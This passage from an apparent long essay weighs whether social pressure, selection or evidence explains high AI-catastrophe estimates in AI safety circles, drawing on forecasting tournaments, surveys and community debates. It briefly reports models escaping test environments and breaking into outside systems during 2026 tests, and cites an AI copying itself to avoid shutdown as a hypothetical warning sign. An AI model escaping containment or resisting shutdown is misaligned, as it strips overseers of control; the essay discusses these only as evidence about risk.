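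Surveys of safety researchers also have a selection problem, because some people don't reply. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, the 2021 survey with medians of 20% and 30%, went to about 117 people, and 44 responded. Another survey of a similar group at around the same time found a median of only 10%, although its question covered more kinds of AI catastrophe and so should have drawn higher answers. The organiser of the first survey was known to be pessimistic. According to a comment under the results, he suggested that this may have influenced people's answers, or that an earlier forum discussion may have anchored them. If so, social pressure could account for several percentage points of a published median even if nobody's real opinion had changed.

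The 2026 survey of leaders has similar weaknesses. One reader complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then presented the results as what leaders think. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic implied, since many attendees probably filled in the survey before they had read much. The complaint was mainly about attendees' answers on how to spend money, which a reading list can influence more easily than a P(doom) someone has held for years.

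### A tournament and an eight-week debate

Presenting the arguments to people outside these communities is one way to test how persuasive they are by themselves. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Months of discussion barely brought the two groups' forecasts closer together. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

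Individual answers varied enormously around the medians. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

The debate may not have been very good. One participant wrote that only about a third of his team took part in the discussion, and that one man insisted humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Small shifts of opinion in a group like this are weak evidence about the quality of the arguments, because many members may never have engaged with them.

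The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to one another. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

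| Median | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics hardly moved, even when the change is measured in odds. Percentage points are a misleading measure because an argument that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by ten would take a sceptic from 0.1% to only 1%, but a newcomer from 5% to 34%. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, which would take the newcomer from 5% to 6%. For her to reach 25%, her odds would have to rise more than sixfold.

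The sceptics may have been stubborn. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps. Those habits help with most forecasts of next year's elections or oil prices, but could mislead a forecaster about something unprecedented. Many sceptics had probably also met the main arguments before, so their estimate of 0.10% may already have reflected them.

One reader of the results defended the worried experts' long arguments, saying that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain in several steps why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past. A second reader thought this was probably true but didn't solve the problem, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If this one could not persuade clever people with good records of prediction that the chance of catastrophe was even 1% or 2%, the second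 reader argued, it probably wasn't strong enough. This reader also said that the sceptics had little to lose by admitting a mistake, whereas the worried experts, if they are right, are among the most important people in history.

Failure to agree is also normal in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked academics who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, and about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. The AI project chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it left out the undecided, who are most like newcomers and should be the most affected by arguments.

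The worried experts' median estimate fell from 25% to 20% after eight weeks of contact with people outside their usual circle. We would expect such a drop if like-minded company had been keeping their estimates high. But many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project, and in a group of 11, one or two people could have moved the median by five points.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants which future events would change their minds. For both groups, including the sceptics, one of the most informative was whether their own peers changed their minds. This reliance on peers could be sensible, because peers notice evidence that one person misses, or it could be conformity.

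Optimists and pessimists about AI risk seem to disagree about things that evidence could settle. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly over what causes what and what will happen, and much less over current facts or values. However, the guests' stated reasons may not be what convinced them, and the study did not examine this.

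### A short reading, a talk and some test messages

Field ran a small experiment with people who know a lot about AI but mostly work outside AI safety. He emailed 1,090 researchers and engineers and got 111 responses. Each person rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

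Respondents became very slightly more concerned after reading, but chance could explain the change, and the warnings raised concern no more than the news article did. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of a book-length argument.

Field found that respondents who were less familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be less worried. For example, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

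This would support the evidence explanation, but selection could produce the same pattern, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship, and including them would have strengthened the link. Even so, familiarity with one central concept correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Knowledge can also make a risk seem less plausible. The Finnish data scientist found engineered pandemics plausible and AI catastrophe far-fetched, then realised that she believed only in the risks she had no training in.

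The test took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

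| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The overall average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares point out that even before the talk, the audience's average was far above the 16.2% in the 2023 survey of researchers. The event added about six points to that 34-point difference. The wording of the question and two years of progress in AI explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend a talk about everyone dying are also an unusual sample, so selection probably raised the average much more than the talk did.

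The change among relative beginners is still striking because it happened within an hour and without the influence of housemates. It fits the idea that arguments have most effect on people who haven't heard them before, but beginners may also be more easily swayed by a confident speaker or a sympathetic room. The study had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. There was also no later survey, so any rise in estimates may have faded by the next morning. The difference between beginners and experts is based on small numbers, since only two experts changed their answers.

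Most of the public seems harder to mobilise with warnings about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The test measured how well a message might mobilise people, so it doesn't show whether respondents thought extinction unlikely or preferred not to think about it.

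Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to take AI risk more seriously, suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to hear a message about their own death and act on it. If so, the effects of selection and argument are hard to separate, because the communities attract people who find the argument persuasive. Their experience of being persuaded would then be a poor guide to how the argument affects everyone else.

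### The events of 2025 and 2026

Most of the forecasts above are old. The adversarial collaboration, for example, ended a few months after GPT-4 was released. AI has since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Kestin and Soares note was more than ten years earlier than forecasters had once expected. It has also contributed new results to theoretical physics, and in the break-ins of summer 2026, models escaped from their test environments. The isolated reader would know all of this from the newspapers.

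The tournament's participants underestimated near-term AI progress. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to results on AI tests that then happened, and that the experts had also been far too cautious. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.4% less, but it doesn't prove that the figure is too low, because someone can misjudge how soon a machine will solve a mathematics problem and still be right about whether it will kill people.

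Faster progress is also relevant to only part of the dispute. In 2023 the sceptics already saw a 90% chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100, so its early arrival can't raise that figure much. Faster progress should still worry them, because their low estimates of catastrophe also relied on slow change, with AI taking another 350 years after 2100 to replace humans as the main force in the world.

The break-ins are more directly relevant. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Their leading example was an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A model that breaks into outside systems during a test has done something many people considered science fiction in 2023, though it falls short of that example. By their own standard, the sceptics should now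 be at least somewhat more worried.

The same evidence can widen the gap between two groups even when they agree on what it means. Suppose both think the events of these two years are three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptics' estimate then rises from 0.12% to 0.36%, and the worried experts' from 20% to 43%. The gap more than doubles, from 20 points to over 42, although both groups have been equally reasonable. A survey that found the communities' estimates rising further above everyone else's after 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of an echo chamber.

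The factor of 3 is only an illustration, and some evidence points the other way. Some attendees of the February 2026 summit thought companies had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones.

### What a social cause would prove

Sempere noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous, and he took this as a sign of unhealthy social pressure. He argued that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more open to a group's unusual beliefs, whether those beliefs are true or false. He also suspected that some local leaders treated high estimates of the risk as the rational ones, which gave people an incentive to find reasons for them.

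He quoted a CFAR co-founder, who had since left, as saying that the organisation's workshops had a hidden aim of "luring people into being scared about AI risk" and perhaps recruiting them to do work like MIRI's. But one participant who attended workshops in 2013 and 2018 found neither dishonest. Someone who had worked with CFAR said that many of the staff were extremely worried about AI risk, but taught ways of thinking and never tried to apply them to AI safety. These accounts may all be accurate, because the workshops changed over the years. None of them includes anyone's estimate of AI risk before and after a workshop.

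Even if Sempere is right about the pressure, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

How a newcomer arrived at her estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe matters to people who want to use it as evidence. If living in a group house would have brought her to 40% whether or not AI was dangerous, her estimate gives them no reason to change their own. She should likewise return to the estimate that the arguments and events support on their own. That may be 30% or 3%, but the social pressure doesn't show that the risk is zero.

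In practice, people guess how large the correction should be. One of Sempere's readers found the most worried researchers' arguments persuasive and arrived at a fairly high estimate of the risk, but lowered it to about 5% because of doubts like Sempere's about the researchers' social environment. The reader noted that pessimists who expect this discount have a reason to exaggerate. Another reader thought 5% had become a polite way to say "can't rule it out", and asked why people chose 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000.

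One of Sempere's critics argued that society in general pushes harder against the idea of AI catastrophe than the Bay Area pushes for it, because an AI that kills everyone sounds like the plot of a film. The critic found it easier to weigh the arguments properly with friends who didn't laugh. This complicates the comparison with the isolated twin, who knows nobody in the community but presumably has colleagues and relatives. If they make her embarrassed to take the subject seriously, some of the difference between her and the newcomer exists because the people around her have reduced her concern. Without an agreed expert estimate as a baseline, it is hard to say whose view social pressure has moved further from what she would think if left alone.

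### How much of the gap each explanation can bear

Selection could explain the whole gap between the leaders' average risk estimate and that of AI researchers in general, because the worried 40% of researchers already averaged at least 32% in 2023. But selection cannot explain why someone's estimate rises from 5% to 25% after joining, and the surveys of effective altruists show that members often change their minds about what matters most.

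Evidence could explain much of the person's move from 5% to 25%. If the events of 2025 and 2026 triple her odds, her estimate would rise to about 14%, which accounts for nine of the 20 points, and her twin's would rise by the same amount. The arguments might account for the other 11 points, since the near-beginners at Harvard rose by 12 points in an hour, though pressure from the speaker and the audience may have caused some of that rise. But if the arguments affected her as little as they affected the sceptics in 2023, they would add only about a point.

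Social influence accounts for whatever remains. For one newcomer, that could be none of the 20 points or around half, or more if she gives the recent events less weight. It is harder to believe that social influence explains most of the difference between the leaders and other researchers. Many of the leaders would need to have had much lower estimates when they joined, and the survey did not collect those earlier estimates.

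## Pressures and practices that lower estimates and fear

Social influence can also lower a newcomer's estimate. She may hear colleagues laugh at a figure of 60%, take a job at an AI company, or learn to discuss only milder dangers with politicians. Any of these could cause attenuation, leaving her estimate below her isolated twin's.

### The dispute over moderates

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how AI companies could reduce the risk from their own systems. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he divided people worried about AI into radicals, who campaign for drastic restrictions as MIRI does, and moderates like himself, who look for cheap precautions that companies might accept. He argued that moderates have to think more carefully because their audience knows more. If he bluffs to a company's staff, they notice and think less of him.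 Radicals have more reason to sound confident, he argued, because they mostly address politicians and the public, who can't check the details and whose attention is hard to get.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe two forecasts that he thought looked absurd in hindsight. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report gave a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI, and Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Yudkowsky thought moderates are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things", because such forecasts let them socialise with Open Philanthropy's circle without making anyone uncomfortable.

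People could lower their estimates without lying. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities. Suppose an argument has six steps and someone's honest probability for each is 95%. The product is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If she lowers each step to 80% because 95% sounds overconfident, the product falls to 0.8⁶, or about 26%, though no single step looks unreasonable.

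Yudkowsky gave no direct evidence that Cotra or Carlsmith had shaded their figures. He also dated Cotra's report to 2021 instead of 2020, and described Carlsmith's 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents at all, when it was the chance of strong incentives to build one kind of advanced planning AI. He acknowledged both mistakes when commenters corrected him. One commenter read Yudkowsky's 2021 criticism of Cotra as implying a median date of around 2040. Another pointed out, in a comment later withdrawn, that Cotra had given about a 25% chance by that year, so the two forecasts were not very far apart.

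Many careful people underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A wish to fit in socially at Open Philanthropy is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' error, because most of them presumably had no standing there to protect, and they did worse than the experts. A general bias against rapid change doesn't explain it either, since the same forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.

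Forecasters can also learn from such mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which machine learning researchers forecast better in the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, though they underestimated results on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

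However, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

One commenter noticed that Yudkowsky and Shlegeris were also partly arguing about different things, because moderate methods don't require moderate beliefs. Someone could put P(doom) at 70% and still try to persuade a company to add one more safety test. Another commenter thought that most of the advantages Shlegeris listed would apply even more to a physicist. Moderates may think clearly partly because they have chosen easier questions, which may not be the ones that most need answering.

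### Ridicule, salaries and officials

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, once imagined what might happen if an AI company declared its technology unsafe and stopped. The world might take notice, or people might laugh at "those crazy safety doomers" and keep racing. A community member who expects ridicule may say the chance of catastrophe is 10% when she thinks it is 40%, and she may eventually believe the lower figure. Ridicule can also raise her estimate if it provokes her into defending her view repeatedly.

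Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he listed several ways the job might bias him. The company could be an echo chamber, and his salary and shares would give him a reason not to harm its business. He planned to keep talking to people with different views and to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. Anthropic had also agreed that he could write freely about AI, though he would need approval to write about his work there.

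Even so, he wrote that what companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. This is higher than his earlier estimate of 5%, although the two figures may not describe quite the same event. He wrote it before he started work, so what he says after a few years there will be a better test of the job's influence.

In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee said that shares had a tiny effect on their judgement compared with other pressures, such as their social environment and a secure, high-status job. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. A third recalled an argument that having all your friends and colleagues believe something probably distorts your thinking more than shares do, and added that this applies to pessimists too.

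People who work in AI policy may also understate their fears to seem credible to officials. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years. A newcomer who heard several specialists mention only mild dangers might have concluded that they weren't very worried.

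Soares thinks speaking plainly works better, but his evidence is mixed. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was later vetoed, to be more explicit about extinction. Afterwards, one of them thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid for politicians to see what it was about. He admitted that the outcome was consistent with both views. He also reported that five of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached about their book praised it strongly, but most elected officials they approached declined to comment.

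### How one community can push both ways

Suppose five colleagues privately put P(doom) at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. At a policy office where anything above 10% sounds unserious, the three with higher estimates say 10%. The two with estimates below 20% say 20% when they are at a group house where lower numbers sound naive.

| Setting | What the five people say | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 21% |
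| Policy office | 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 9% |
| Group house | 20%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 26% |

A newcomer who knows them only from the office will think informed people are less than half as worried as they are. If she gives their apparent opinion any weight, her own estimate will be lower than if they had spoken candidly. A friend of hers who meets them only at the house will make the opposite mistake. The two pressures cancel out only for someone who happens to hear the right mixture of both.

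The argument about moderates involved pressure both to lower and to raise estimates. Yudkowsky complained about pressure to sound reasonable, while a commenter worried that his own confident tone made some readers more comfortable asserting a high P(doom). Attitudes outside the community also change. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had lost interest in the subject. Months later, the subject returned to the headlines.

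Pressure to sound calm doesn't necessarily make people calm. A policy adviser who says at work that the chance of AI catastrophe is 10%, but believes it is 40%, may be just as frightened as her peers in the group house and have no coworker she can tell.

### Estimating before talking

People can try to reduce amplification in several ways, which act on different mechanisms:

| Practice | What it acts on | What it should mainly change |
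|---|---|---|
| Writing down an estimate before discussion | Comparison with others in the room | Estimate |
| Tracing claims to their source | Distorted retelling and double counting | Estimate |
| Inviting informed sceptics | A one-sided pool of arguments | Estimate |
| Keeping friends and work outside the community | Comparison, repeated exposure and contagious fear | Both |
| Separating home from office | Hours spent with the same worried people | Distress |
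| Limiting news checking | Repeated exposure | Distress |
| Peer therapy groups | Brooding | Distress |

The first has the best evidence, from research on the Delphi method, a structured way to make group estimates. Each person answers privately, and a coordinator then shares the group's answers with everyone, often with anonymous reasons. People revise their answers, and after a few rounds the coordinator usually takes the median. Since the answers are anonymous, nobody can impress a senior researcher by matching her estimate.

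In experiments that began in 1968, the RAND Corporation asked students almanac questions and found that face-to-face discussion made groups' estimates less accurate more often than not. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed later research. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. In 12 studies they also did better than the combined answers of people who never interacted, and in two they did worse. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, so a reading group probably doesn't need to follow the Delphi procedure exactly.

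Many of these studies used simplified versions of the method, and all of them measured accuracy on questions with known answers. Nobody can score a P(doom) that way. Collecting answers privately also doesn't correct for selection, because the median estimate in a group of worried people still reflects their worry.

The 2022 tournament also began with private forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although simply extending past trends did just as well. A group house could copy the first step by having people privately write their forecasts on slips of paper before dinner.

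### Checking sources and inviting sceptics

Tracing a claim to its source can correct it quickly. When Yudkowsky misdescribed Carlsmith's 80%, a commenter quoted the report, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. But he didn't withdraw his verdict on the report. Similarly, in Jagiello and Hills's experiment, showing participants the original articles did little to change the tone of their messages. Newcomers could avoid double counting by grouping estimates that have the same origin. That would leave them fewer items to combine, which helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants, though no one has tested it with P(doom).

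The best evidence on inviting sceptics is the eight-week project that slightly lowered the worried experts' median estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. On average, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between them. The worried experts cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. A sceptic who visits a reading group could therefore spend an evening discussing a question that wouldn't change anyone's mind. The organiser could reduce that risk by asking members beforehand what would change their minds.

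### Distance from the community and the Lightcone offices

No experiment has tested whether friends or work outside these communities change anyone's estimate or distress. Jessica Taylor's former colleague at MIRI had an outside social life and seems to have fared better, but this is only one case. In October 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong and Lighthaven, wrote that many people in AI alignment had told him they thought better after leaving Berkeley or the core of its social scene. He didn't know whether their work had improved. Outside friends could also push an estimate too low if they treat the subject as a joke.

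There is no direct evidence about separating home from office either. The closest case is Lightcone's decision to close its shared offices in Berkeley in March 2023. It had opened them in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. About 500 to 600 people, including guests, had used them, and the rent was $70,000 a month.

Most of the reasons were unrelated to contagious fear. Habryka had lost trust in the wider effective altruism and AI safety network, especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded some of it, including Lightcone. He feared that the network had helped create the leading AI companies and sped up AI. His colleague Ben Pace added that running two sites stretched the staff, and that many newcomers seemed to want a good job more than a solution. He was also disappointed that people in the offices had not invested more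 in one another. He blamed this partly on the offices being separate from their social lives, which comes close to an argument against keeping home and work apart.

Some of Habryka's reasons concerned social influence, mainly pressure to be respectable. He had given in to pressure to exclude interesting but awkward people. Influential people had asked him to delete or discourage posts on LessWrong, including some about how little OpenAI seemed to care about alignment. He also thought people in the network found it hard to consider slowing AI down. Yudkowsky has made similar complaints about moderates. Neither Habryka nor Pace said that sharing an office had made anyone more afraid of AI.

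So many people lost a shared workplace at once that surveying them before and after the closure might have shown whether it affected their P(doom) or mood. Pace interviewed 16 people about what the closure would mean for them, but nobody seems to have measured P(doom) or mood. GPT-4 also came out that month, which would have made any change hard to interpret.

### Less news and more support

Someone who checks AI news every hour could read a summary every Sunday instead. She would miss little evidence about the long-term risk, so her P(doom) should be about the same at the end of the week. She might feel calmer, but nobody appears to have tested this on people worried about AI. The Facebook experiment changed the mood of what people read, not how often they read it. A weekly summary is easy to try, except for people whose jobs require them to respond quickly to news.

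Peer therapy groups have slightly more evidence behind them, since Rethink Wellbeing tracks its participants' symptoms. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway, so only a comparison group can show how much a programme helped. The effect probably also depends on what members do together. If they spend each session comparing fears about extinction, they could end up co-ruminating.

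Someone who doesn't understand AI can still offer comfort. At a retreat in about 2015, Valentine told a facilitator that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator didn't follow all of it but could see that Valentine was upset, and offered a hug. Valentine cried and felt better without learning anything new about existential risk.

### The 2028 proposal

In June 2025 Valentine asked LessWrong's members to agree to pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today". Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls too far. Setting the condition in advance makes it harder to find new excuses for carrying on.

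Valentine suspected that some members were expressing old emotional pain as fear for the world. If so, friends who agreed that the situation was terrifying would make the fear worse without comforting anyone. Valentine wasn't sure of this, and accepted that the danger from AI was real, but argued that frightening people into action makes sense when a house is burning, not when it is sinking into quicksand over decades, because people can't stay that alarmed for so long.

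Habryka objected that most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would not contradict their forecasts. Another commenter pointed out that slow progress would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but not about how dangerous it will be. A third thought the plan was backwards, and that people should relax now and work harder as the danger gets closer. Valentine agreed, but hadn't expected anyone to accept that.

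Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, denied that he and his co-authors had chosen an early date to scare people. Over the previous year, his median forecast had slipped by about a year, to the end of 2028, and he said the change was a psychological relief. His case is slight evidence against the idea that alarm in the community only ever seems to rise.

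Valentine replied to several critics that they had missed the main question of what people would expect to see if the alarm came from distress rather than events. AI progress since then has made the original test much less useful. January 2028 is very unlikely to feel like June 2025 after the Olympiad result, which came within weeks of the essay, and the break-ins of 2026. But real danger and exaggerated alarm can exist together, so these events don't answer Valentine's question.

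A more precise version would have each person write down what she expects to happen by a certain date. Suppose a newcomer's P(doom) is 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. She thinks that if catastrophe is coming, there is an 80% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down before 2028, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If no AI does so, she should multiply her odds by 0.2/0.6:

2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or about 18%

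If one does, her odds double and her estimate rises to about 57%. Because she has written down both figures, she and her friends can check in 2028 whether she has changed her mind as much as she said she would.
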